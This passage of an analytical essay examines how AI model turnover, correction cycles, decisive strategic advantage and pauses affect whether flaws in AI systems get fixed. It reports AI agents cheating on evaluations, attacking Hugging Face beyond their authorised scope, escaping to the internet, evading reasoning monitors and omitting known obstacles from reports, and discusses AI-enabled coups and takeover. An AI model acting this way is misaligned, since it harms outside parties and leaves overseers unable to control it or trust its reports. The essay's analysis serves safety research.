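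They think choices about an AI's character could last for several reasons. People's expectations form around the first AI systems they use, so a public used to AI with ethical commitments might be horrified by one without them, while a public used to obedient tools might accept anything legal. Regulators and companies would then build on those expectations. Employees may resist changing what they have always done, and the company keeps the training data it collected for the old character. Long relationships with AI assistants may change people's own values. Each generation of AI also helps develop the next.

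MacAskill and Davidson also set out the case against their view. Companies need profits, satisfied users and public approval, and these pressures may force them all to adopt a similar character or to let each customer choose one. Users can override a character by giving instructions, splitting a task into harmless-looking parts or retraining the model. On this view, competition undoes whatever a company chooses today.

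They accept that this considerably narrows the range of possible characters, but deny that it determines which one results. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already differ noticeably, and all remain in use. Markets also put little pressure on behaviour in rare situations, such as a constitutional crisis, where it could matter most. If AI progress became very fast, competition might not have time to remove choices that only slightly reduced profits.

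This exchange rests almost entirely on argument. MacAskill and Davidson argue that public opinion is malleable, citing past swings in attitudes to nuclear power, the pesticide DDT and facial recognition. These swings show that opinion can move, but not that AI companies would follow it for long. Anthropic replaced its constitution after less than three years, which suggests that employees are so far only weakly attached to old choices. And if a few thousand examples can change much of a model's measured behaviour, companies should find inherited character easy to change once they notice it and want to.

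Companies may not want to make these fixes, however, and competition may not force them to. Competition can undo a company's original choice and still preserve a trait that customers reward. Many users like to hear that they are right, so every company has some reason to keep its models agreeable, whichever company leads and however easy the fix. Sycophancy was also the fault that the automated researchers reduced least.

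## Turnover compared with the pace of rising stakes

Even when companies want to fix a flaw, the number of replacements per year doesn't tell us whether they will fix it in time. Seven replacements a year is plenty if AI systems become slightly more dangerous each year, but very few if the systems go from harmless to uncontrollable within months. A better measure compares replacements with progress:

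replacements per unit of progress = replacements per year ÷ units of progress per year

If turnover and AI progress both double in speed, developers get as many new models as before on the way to any given level of capability. If only progress speeds up, they get fewer. We have to measure progress by capability because nobody has a unit of danger.

### Two ways to count

From GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 126.2 to 162.5, according to Epoch AI's September table. The lead changed 17 times during that rise, so each change raised the record by about 2.1 points on average. On a benchmark where the old leader scores 50%, a model 2.1 points stronger should score about 61% if scores rise as steeply with capability as they do on ARC-AGI, and about 54% if they rise as gradually as they do on WeirdML.

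The gains varied widely around the average. The reasoning models o1-mini and o1 gained 6.6 and 6.0 points over the models they replaced, together more than a third of the rise across all 17 changes. GPT-5 Pro gained only 0.3 points.

A second unit is METR's time horizon, the estimated length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that the time horizon was doubling roughly every four months. METR's own estimates of the doubling time, from January, were 89 days for the period since 2024 and 196 days for the whole series since 2019. The table shows what each doubling time implies if the leading model changes every seven weeks.

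| Time horizon doubles every | Changes of leader per doubling | Growth in task length from one leader to the next |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 4.0 | 19% |
| 4 months | 2.5 | 32% |
| 89 days | 1.8 | 46% |
| 4 weeks (hypothetical) | 0.6 | 236% |

In the last row, each new leader can handle tasks more than three times as long as the previous leader could. But that row assumes that progress speeds up while companies keep replacing models at the present pace. If releases sped up as much as progress did, there would still be 2.5 changes per doubling, and the optimistic inference would be just as strong.

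### Whether turnover speeds up with progress

GPT-4's year in the lead shows that progress can be fast without turnover. Google's PaLM 2 scored 114.7 in May 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 119.5 in July, and Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 in February 2024. OpenAI's rivals gained about 12 points in nine months, roughly as fast as the frontier has moved since the first reasoning models. The lead changed only at the end because the rivals had started so far behind.

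Progress at the frontier then sped up. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster that October. If turnover follows progress, changes of leader should have sped up too. We can check this by dividing the record at Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the last leader before reasoning models:

| Period | Changes of leader | Points gained | Changes per year | Points per year | Points per change |
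|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (March 2023 to June 2024) | 4 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| The same, without GPT-4's year in the lead | 3 | 3.5 | 9.8 | 11.4 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5 (June 2024 to June 2026) | 13 | 32.5 | 6.6 | 16.5 | 2.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.2 (June to November 2026) | 2 | About 11 | 4.8 | About 27 | About 6 |

Between the first period and the third, the points gained per change at least doubled whether or not we include GPT-4's year, but the direction of turnover depends on that choice. If we include that year, turnover roughly doubled and progress became more than five times as fast. If we leave it out, turnover fell by a third and progress sped up by almost half.

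The last row continues the pattern but is weak evidence. It covers only two changes, and Epoch AI's revisions may account for two or three of the 11 points. Fable 5.2's score of 174 was at the top of the range, roughly 164 to 174, that Epoch AI's earlier trend implied for mid-November. AI's growing contribution to AI research could explain the jump, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is only one data point.

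So far, turnover has not kept up with progress. This may be because much of the work of a release takes about the same time however much the model has improved. A company has to test the model, prepare its servers and tell its customers. Companies also choose release dates partly in response to rivals. If these patterns persist while research speeds up, each release will bring a larger increase in ability.

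### Why recent time horizons are hard to read

The time-horizon figures are less reliable than the index because METR's software tasks are now too short to measure the best models precisely. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that level in spring 2026.

Some models also cheat. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in July and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts. Counting cheated tasks as successes may overstate the length of tasks the model can do honestly, while counting them as failures may understate it, because the model might have found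 an honest solution.

Smaller errors matter too. In March METR corrected its method and lowered its estimates of recent horizons by up to 20%. At a doubling time of four months, 20% is five to six weeks of progress, almost as long as a typical lead lasts. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

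Longer tasks would help tell strong models apart. Epoch AI and METR built MirrorCode, in which a model works alone for up to several weeks to rebuild an existing program from scratch. The best score was 56% when Epoch AI reported on it in July, so stronger models could still score higher.

According to Zvi, OpenAI has suggested a different unit for tracking progress, the perplexity of base models, and has published this figure for its own models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a base model is one that has finished its main training run but not its post-training. Base-model perplexity doesn't run out of hard questions as a benchmark does, but it leaves out everything that post-training adds, including most of the gain from reasoning.

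Naam objects to the whole approach in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark and that AI does much worse on real work. He says the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time inside the company grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted.

OpenAI's data do show agents struggling with tasks far shorter than 16 hours. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. OpenAI warns that the trend is hard to interpret because its staff may have given the agents different kinds of task as the models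 improved. If staff gave better agents harder work, the success rate would understate progress.

If Naam is right, AI is gaining less real ability per change of leader than the table of doubling times suggests, and developers have more time. But a model can be dangerous even if it can't do a job reliably. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems while they were still failing most research tasks that take a few hours.

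### The correction cycle

A new model corrects a flaw only if someone has noticed the flaw and fixed it. The correction cycle is the time from a flaw showing itself to a fixed system replacing the flawed one. The number of cycles that fit into the time available is

chances to correct = time available ÷ (time to notice + time to fix and replace)

The time available begins when the flaw first appears in a system too weak to do irreparable damage. It ends when a system with the same flaw could do such damage.

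Suppose people need two months to notice a flaw, and the company needs three more to fix it and replace the system. The cycle is then five months long:

| Time available | Changes of leader, at one every seven weeks | Chances to correct |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 15 | 4.8 |
| 5 months | 3 | 1 |
| 2 months | 1 | 0.4 |

With 24 months, developers can try a fix, see it fail and try again several times. With five months, they get one attempt and no time to learn whether it worked. With two months, they can't finish even one attempt, although a new model will probably take the lead in that time.

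Automated research could shorten the cycle as well as the time available. Suppose AI makes progress ten times as fast, so that 24 months of progress takes 2.4 months. If it also makes fixing ten times as fast, the three months become about nine days. But if people still need two months to notice the flaw, the whole cycle takes 2.3 months, and the 4.8 chances fall to about one. More generally, if progress and fixing both become k times as fast and noticing doesn't speed up,

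chances to correct = T ÷ (k × N + F)

where T is the original time available, N is the time to notice, and F is the original time to fix and replace. With T = 24, N = 2 and F = 3, the result is 4.8 when k is 1, 2.2 when k is 4 and 1.0 when k is 10. A company that used automated research only to fix flaws faster would still lose most of its chances.

People may also become slower to notice flaws as they run more agents, because nobody can read everything that 16 agents do. According to the iXBT article, agent work per OpenAI researcher rose from half an eight-hour day to 5.7 such days for each day the researcher works. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16.

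OpenAI uses AI monitors to watch the agents, but its newer models are harder to monitor. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning, at least in some tests. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Zvi notes that monitors with access to both a model's reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

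### The Hugging Face incident, date by date

OpenAI went through a correction cycle in the summer of 2026 that can be dated. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. The dates up to 28 August come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its *Path to Astra* and press coverage.

| Date in 2026 | Event or decision | Days since the attack began |
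|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them | 9 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning; its largest planned run stays on hold | 38 |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the largest run | 48 |
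| 3 September | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra | 54 |
| 20 September | A research model gains limited access to the internet, and OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | 71 |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training | 82 |

OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack to its agents and another 39 to restart its largest run. If the restart marks the end of the correction, the cycle lasted 48 days. But the next incident came only 23 days later.

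OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI fixed those weaknesses and blocked internet access before it resumed training. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said that agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

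The September model got out through a configuration error, so one could call this a new flaw with a short cycle of its own. But the July repairs were supposed to keep agents where they belonged, and they failed to do so. If we count both incidents as one problem, the correction took at least 82 days:

| Time available | Chances with a 48-day cycle | Chances with an 82-day cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 15 | 8.9 |
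| 5 months | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 2 months | 1.3 | 0.7 |

Both cycles are shorter than the five months in the earlier example, which is encouraging. OpenAI could move quickly because it was mostly repairing the software and network restrictions around its models, which takes less time than training a new model.

OpenAI also claims to have corrected the behaviour of the models themselves. It built a test, based on the incident, of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, attacked targets outside its authorised scope 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. That would be a large improvement in under eight weeks. But it is OpenAI's own test of a fault it already knew about, and Astra's better behaviour may come partly from training done before July. The model that reached the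 internet in September was a research model, so Astra's result may not apply to it.

The incident was also unusually easy to notice, because the victim was another company that could detect the attack and announce it. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. Some of those organisations presumably hadn't noticed. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on 22 October that they had found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

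The second round of testing also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Brotli's developers had fixed it in February without realising that it was a security risk, and they did not release the corrected version until OpenAI told them about the risk. An attacker could therefore have exploited the flaw in the released version for at least seven months after the fix was written.

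### Stakes that rise in steps

Danger may rise in steps as capability improves. A model that can't quite keep itself running on stolen computers is much less dangerous than one that can. If stakes rise this way, the average number of replacements per point isn't very useful. We would need to know how many correction cycles fit in before the next step, and developers may not know when it will come.

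If a flaw appears only after the stakes jump, developers have no time to fix it beforehand, and a shorter correction cycle doesn't help. But if it appears early and the stakes then stay level for a long time before they jump, developers may get more chances to fix it than a smooth trend would suggest.

The evidence for steps is mixed. The index jumped with o1-mini and o1, but the next 11 changes of leader each added between 0.3 and 3.2 points. Crossing one of OpenAI's official thresholds looks like a step, but it can happen even if the underlying ability rises smoothly. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and its companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, doesn't meet it.

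### Abilities that matter more than the average

The index averages many abilities, but a particular danger may depend on only one or two. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch's index but 164 on the software engineering version, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. So Astra took the overall lead in September without leading in software. That change is not relevant to someone worried about AI that writes malicious code, but some other changes that never appeared in the overall ranking are.

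Models far behind the leader can also be dangerous. In an offline experiment, researchers at Epoch gave the open-weight model GLM 5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but that had not yet reached users. The model worked out from the fixes how to attack six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each, as Bogaart and colleagues reported in November. It failed to do the same to Chrome. Anyone who has downloaded GLM 5.3 can keep running it after a new model takes the lead.

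The lag of open-weight models gives a rough estimate of the time available in this case. In October, Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. If defenders learn what is coming by testing the closed models, they have that long to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same ability. That period has room for one five-month cycle, but it must also cover the time users take to install the fixes, which the software's makers only partly control.

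### Replacements that correct nothing

A new model can also keep its predecessor's flaws or add new ones. According to the OpenAI report that Zvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it described its work. OpenAI also found that both GPT-6.2 models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks. It adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests, which Zvi says partly solved the problem. He thinks similar scores mean that OpenAI is losing ground, because more capable models need better behaviour to be equally safe and are better at recognising tests.

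We can adjust for this by multiplying the number of replacements by the share that fix the flaw in question. If one new leader in five fixes it, and the lead changes 2.5 times per doubling of the time horizon, there is one correction every two doublings, so the tasks a model can do become four times as long between corrections. We don't know the true share, but it is surely higher for faults that customers complain about.

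The count can also understate how quickly companies correct problems, because some corrections don't appear in any ranking of models. Between 20 September and 1 October, OpenAI closed several of its agents' escape routes without releasing a new model. A company can improve its monitoring, restrict what its agents can reach or change a model's instructions in days, and these may be the quickest corrections available. But they work by containing a flawed model, which becomes harder as the model gets better at finding ways out.

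## Decisive advantage and the end of competition

Replacing an AI system can correct its flaws only while someone is free to build and use the replacement. So far this has been easy, because every leading AI company has had rivals close behind it. But one company or country might become strong enough to stop all the others, and the choices it had made by then could last as long as it wanted to keep them.

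### What counts as a decisive advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, quote his definition: technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination". The definition concerns what the holder could do, so a country might have such an advantage and never use it. More familiar ways of being ahead give much less power:

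| Way of being ahead | Example | What the holder can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Market lead | OpenAI had the top model on Epoch's index from April to November 2025 | Stop Google from releasing a better one, which Google then did |
| Monopoly | The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips | Sell them to anyone it likes, because governments restrict its exports |
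| Military edge | The United States has the world's strongest armed forces | Disarm Russia or China without risking nuclear retaliation |

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could disregard those weapons too. Against a nuclear-armed rival, only a strategic monopoly meets Bostrom's definition.

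A country, a company or AI systems themselves could hold a decisive advantage. Carlsmith's first critical try, for example, comes when AI systems have one over humanity. But most of the argument about competition concerns a government or company that keeps control of its AI.

### How competition might end

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, survey what people in the field have written and call one group of views the "dominance doctrine". Applied to turnover, it has four steps:

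1. One developer automates AI research first, and its lead grows until nobody can catch up.
2. It converts the lead into overwhelming power, for instance through new weapons.
3. It uses that power, or the threat of it, to stop all other AI programmes.
4. Nobody is left who could replace its choices against its will.

Bostrom calls the result a "singleton", a world with one highest decision-maker that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

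The doctrine assumes that the winner controls its own AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the rapid progress that might create the lead would also make it easier to lose control. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, add that a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it. Losing control wouldn't restore competition, because AI systems that powerful could stop people from replacing them.

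The first step depends on how automated research changes leads. Even a very large capability lead may be temporary, because followers catch up once the leader's software approaches its limits. The leader must complete the second and third steps before they do. The AI Futures Project published a scenario in which AI progress accelerates sharply in 2027 and 2028, but the group still expected the United States to lead China by only three to six months through 2028.

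Rivals could also steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale, and the highest level would keep out the best-resourced state hackers. Observers generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and a company couldn't reach level 4 or 5 with a few months of fixes. But a thief would still need chips to run the stolen model.

### Turning a lead into power

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Amadori and colleagues, thinks "a lead of mere months could be decisive" during a rapid intelligence explosion. In that period, a few months could separate AI of roughly human ability from AI well beyond it.

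Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a slight lead would be enough for a decisive advantage. They imagine AI passing through numbered levels of capability. An actor at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15, but it doesn't follow that there is any level at which an actor could dominate one a single level below. If progress is gradual, the leader may never get far enough ahead.

One of Katzke and Futerman's two conditions for a decisive military advantage is a sudden leap in military capability, since rivals could match gradual gains with programmes of their own. Transformative AI may not meet this condition. If it spread through economies as gradually as the technologies of the industrial revolution did, other countries could probably keep up militarily.

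Their second condition is that the leader must be able to defeat nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI might do this with, for example, sensors that locate hidden submarines, systems that find every mobile missile launcher, and much better missile defence. These would have to work almost perfectly. If a country had 600 warheads and an attacker destroyed or intercepted 99% of them, six would still get through. The attacker also couldn't test its system against the real arsenal before using it. Given these risks, a leader with a strategic monopoly might not dare to rely on it.

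Subnuclear dominance is easier to reach, but people disagree about how quickly AI could provide it. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that a government could field a new ability in drone control or hacking within weeks of developing it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who think military strength depends mainly on large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, and doubt that AI will quickly bring dominance.

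How quickly a lead in AI capability becomes a practical advantage probably depends on the weapon. Software can spread in weeks. For example, Anthropic says that after Firefox's developers got early access to Claude Mythos Preview, they fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, although that advantage was defensive. Drones take longer because factories have to build them, even if AI designs them overnight.

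### Two companies three months apart

Suppose company B is always three months behind company A. At today's pace, the frontier gains 14 points a year on Epoch's index, and the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months. Then suppose A automates its research and progresses ten times as fast, and B does the same three months later. The AI Futures Project estimated a higher speed-up, 25-fold, for an extreme case.

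Suppose also that A wants to build two weapons. A cyberweapon takes three months to design at today's pace and a week to deploy. A drone fleet takes a year to design and a year to build, and AI speeds up only the design.

| | Today's pace | Ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Time until B reaches A's present level | 3 months | 3 months |
| A's lead on the index | 3.5 points | 35 points, once both have sped up |
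| Length of task A's AI can do, relative to B's | 1.7 times | About 180 times |
| Time until A's cyberweapon is ready | 14 weeks | 16 days |
| Time until A's drone fleet is ready | 24 months | 13 months |

At today's pace, A's lead is smaller than the jump that Claude Fable 5.2 made in November 2026, so B could overtake with one unusually good model. At ten times the pace, the lead is about as large as the gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5. A discovery as large as reasoning models, which added about 13 points, would be more than three times the smaller lead but only about a third of the larger one. Discoveries would also come faster at that pace, but for A as well as B.

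If we count each change of leader since GPT-4, an average gain of 2.1 points, as one of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's levels, their illustrative gap of 15 levels is about 32 points. A's three-month lead is less than two levels at today's pace, which could be trivial, and nearly 17 at the faster pace, which could be decisive. Nobody knows whether 15 levels would be enough for domination, though, and the index was not designed to measure military power.

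The speed-up helps A more with the cyberweapon than with the drone fleet. At the faster pace, A's cyberweapon is ready about ten weeks before B can even start designing one, so A could use it to disable B's computers before B has anything comparable. A's drone fleet is still a year away, and B can start its own ten months before A's is complete. Unless AI also speeds up factories, A's main chance of stopping B is a cyberattack.

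If leaks bring A's discoveries to B after one month instead of three, the gap at the faster pace falls from 35 points to about 12.

### Sabotage and deterrence

Rivals may sabotage the leader before it gains a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will disable any AI project that threatens to give another state a strategic monopoly or to escape its makers' control, and that each state, expecting this, would hold back from such projects. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war, and they think it already describes the situation between the great powers.

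A state could begin by spying on a project, then have insiders or hackers secretly degrade its training runs. If that failed, it could openly use software to attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally use missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think such attacks would be hard to prevent. Nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles, and building one underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total.

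Deterrence of this kind has several weaknesses, most of which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out:

- Sabotage at a few large sites doesn't stop researchers elsewhere from making software more efficient. Eventually a developer might not need a large data centre to pass the old frontier.
- Companies may use AI to fix their security flaws. If hacking and covert sabotage stopped working, only missiles would remain, and a state might fire them at the wrong data centre by mistake.
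- Governments have to understand that others will attack. A leader who didn't share that belief wouldn't be deterred.

In the thought experiment, if A is a government project and has a cyberweapon ready 16 days after it speeds up, a rival has about two weeks to notice the change, agree on what it means and attack. A rival whose spies had watched the project for months would have a better chance of acting in time, and a government that feared being too late might attack before it was sure.

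MAIM would prevent one winner from ending competition, but it would also slow turnover. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a stalemate that delays superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work), though they don't mean it to last for decades. During the stalemate, the most capable systems would stay in use for longer because nobody could safely build their successors.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use game theory to argue that states shouldn't seek such an advantage at all. They start with the payoffs that supporters of a race seem to assume, then lower two of them to allow for the risk of catastrophe and the doubt that winning brings domination:

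| | Payoff assumed by supporters | Revised payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

With the supporters' payoffs, racing is better whatever the rival does. With the revised payoffs, a country that trusts its rival to hold back gains nothing by racing, although racing is still better if the rival races. The numbers only rank the outcomes, and the conclusion depends on that ranking. A government that believes domination is likely and catastrophe isn't will keep the supporters' payoffs.

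### Whether a leader would stop its rivals

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The United States did not attack, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. In the early 1960s American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme and again held back. The American monopoly therefore didn't end competition to build nuclear weapons.

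This precedent is only partly reassuring. The American arsenal was small at first, so an attack would have brought heavy losses and might have failed. Governments have been less restrained when the target was weaker and the attack could stay secret, as with Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. A decisive advantage would make every rival a similarly weak target.

The leader would also have a new reason to stop its rivals. If a rival only three months behind could soon build equally dangerous systems, the leader might fear that the rival would attack or lose control of its AI, and could see stopping the rival as self-defence.

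The leader might not use force. Aschenbrenner suggests that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer China and others a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for accepting limits on the spread of the technology. That would be much better than a war, but it could end competition at the frontier just as surely, because those countries would no longer be free to build rival systems.

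A company has fewer options than a government. It can buy competitors or hire their staff, but it can't lawfully disable their data centres. To go further, it would need its government's help or would have to take over some of the government's powers.

### Seizing power inside one country

Competition could also end if a small group used AI to take control of its own country. Katzke and Futerman argue that any system strong enough to give a state an international advantage would also give the people who control it unprecedented power at home. A race makes this worse because the work has to be quick and secret, so the public has little say. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025), an economist's essay, describes a "tail risk", an unlikely but very bad outcome, in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions.

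Past rulers needed soldiers, police and officials, who could refuse to obey. Anthropic makes this point about China, where it fears that AI could replace the people who carry out surveillance and repression. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the country. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways that it could happen elsewhere:

- A head of state could deploy military or government AI systems that are loyal only to him.
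- Developers could build secret loyalties into AI systems that other people then put to use.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that is very good at planning, persuasion or hacking.

A group taking this route needs an advantage only over its own country's courts, army, public and AI companies. That is much less than world domination requires, because the group doesn't have to overcome another country's nuclear weapons and may not need a large lead over foreign AI developers.

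Competition among those companies offers some protection. If three of them have models of similar ability, conspirators at one must contend with the other two, and officials can use one company's model to look for hidden loyalties in another's. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all American, so a group that controlled the American government could pressure all three at once, no matter how often the lead had passed between them.

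### Anthropic's claim about a lead over China

The most prominent recent claim that a lead could last is in Anthropic's policy paper, where the company says it may be possible to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The United States would have to curb distillation, stop chip smuggling, end the renting of restricted chips abroad and the sale of certain chip-making equipment, and encourage other countries to adopt American AI.

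According to one study Anthropic cites, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if restrictions became stricter. Under the formula linking compute to leads (3.25 months for each doubling of the ratio), this gives a lead of 11 months, assuming that distillation stops completely. A lead of 12 months would need a ratio of about 13 to one, and 24 months would need about 170 to one. So the lower end of Anthropic's range is plausible on compute alone. The upper end requires a further advantage, which Anthropic expects to come from AI's growing role in AI research, as this would turn extra compute into better algorithms.

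In Anthropic's favourable scenario, the lead gives democracies time to set the rules for frontier AI, and their strength deters aggression. Other countries are keener to become American partners, which gives Washington more leverage over Beijing in talks on safety and trade. American companies also feel less pressure to rush out models than they would in a close race.

None of this amounts to world domination. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won. It also uses "lock in" in a different sense from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, since a two-year lead in 2028 needn't settle anything about the long run. The scenario leaves several American companies at the frontier, so they could keep overtaking one another.

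But Anthropic also expects transformative AI by 2028. If progress were ten times as fast by then, a 12-month lead would be worth ten years of progress at today's pace. The Chinese government might reasonably doubt that a rival so far ahead wanted only breathing room. Anthropic thinks a large lead would make the Chinese government more willing to cooperate, while Hendrycks and colleagues think superpowers would sabotage a rival rather than accept a large disadvantage. No precedent settles which view is right.

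Anthropic also says that a lead in capability might not give a lead in power, because China could make up for slightly weaker models by putting them to work faster in its economy and security services.

### Institutions that AI systems enforce

Even a complete victory might not last, since empires have usually decayed from within. Amadori and colleagues note that a state that won an AI race might not remain stable. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AI could remove much of this uncertainty. MacAskill summarises their scheme in the Forethought essay. Suppose one dominant power wants to preserve a constitution forever:

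1. It trains an AI system to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives that system the means of enforcement, for example by building every military and police robot to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building robots that don't.
3. It stores copies of the system in many places, so that no accident or attack destroys them all.
4. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original and has it check that they still have the same goal.

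Human institutions have no equivalent of the fourth step. American judges disagree about what the framers of the US Constitution meant, and MacAskill compares the scheme to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them.

Competition could end without a dominant power. One country could end it within its own borders, and two could set up an AI-enforced treaty if each could verify the other's systems. MacAskill also describes a world in which defence is so much easier than attack that every power keeps what it has, which could end competition for territory.

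An AI-enforced constitution would preserve values more reliably than engineering designs. A ruler has reason to adopt a faster chip or a better type of network because it helps achieve the ruler's existing aims, but has reason to prevent changes to the aims themselves. The American constitution has outlasted nearly every technology of the 1780s, and an AI-enforced one could likewise outlast the computers that first ran it.

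Engineering could still slow down. A holder with no rivals has less reason to hurry, and it might reject a new type of network if the original system couldn't tell whether the new one shared its goals. The original might also be a poor judge of successors much more capable than itself, which would weaken the fourth step.

Safety training falls on both sides of this distinction because it is an engineering method that determines an AI system's goals. If flawed training made the enforcing system slightly misunderstand the constitution, every stored copy would share the error. The original would then approve systems with the same mistake, even after the holder had replaced the chips and the network many times.

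## Pauses and regulation

Companies and governments could also slow AI development on purpose. The systems in use when the slowdown began might then stay in use for longer, preserving early choices, or developers might use the extra time to replace those systems.

Slowing down reduces replacements per year, but it can still give developers more chances to correct a flaw. Suppose AI progresses at half its present speed and companies release half as many models. The leading model then changes three or four times a year instead of seven, but progress that would have taken 24 months takes 48. With a five-month correction cycle, developers get 9.6 chances to correct a flaw in that time instead of 4.8. If the slowdown also doubles the length of the correction cycle, they still get only 4.8. A slowdown therefore helps only if it slows new abilities more than it slows corrections.

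### What companies and governments did in 2026

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the tools a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not ask for the slowdown itself, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

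Anthropic's chief executive went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-level access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then try to coordinate with China. He wants companies to keep training models but spend more time making them safe. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about deception or cyberattacks from the weaker models of that time. He argues that an extra year or two now, before models reach critical abilities, could greatly reduce the risk.

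Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported Amodei, but governments did not. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused to slow down, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold China back with "regulatory monopolies".

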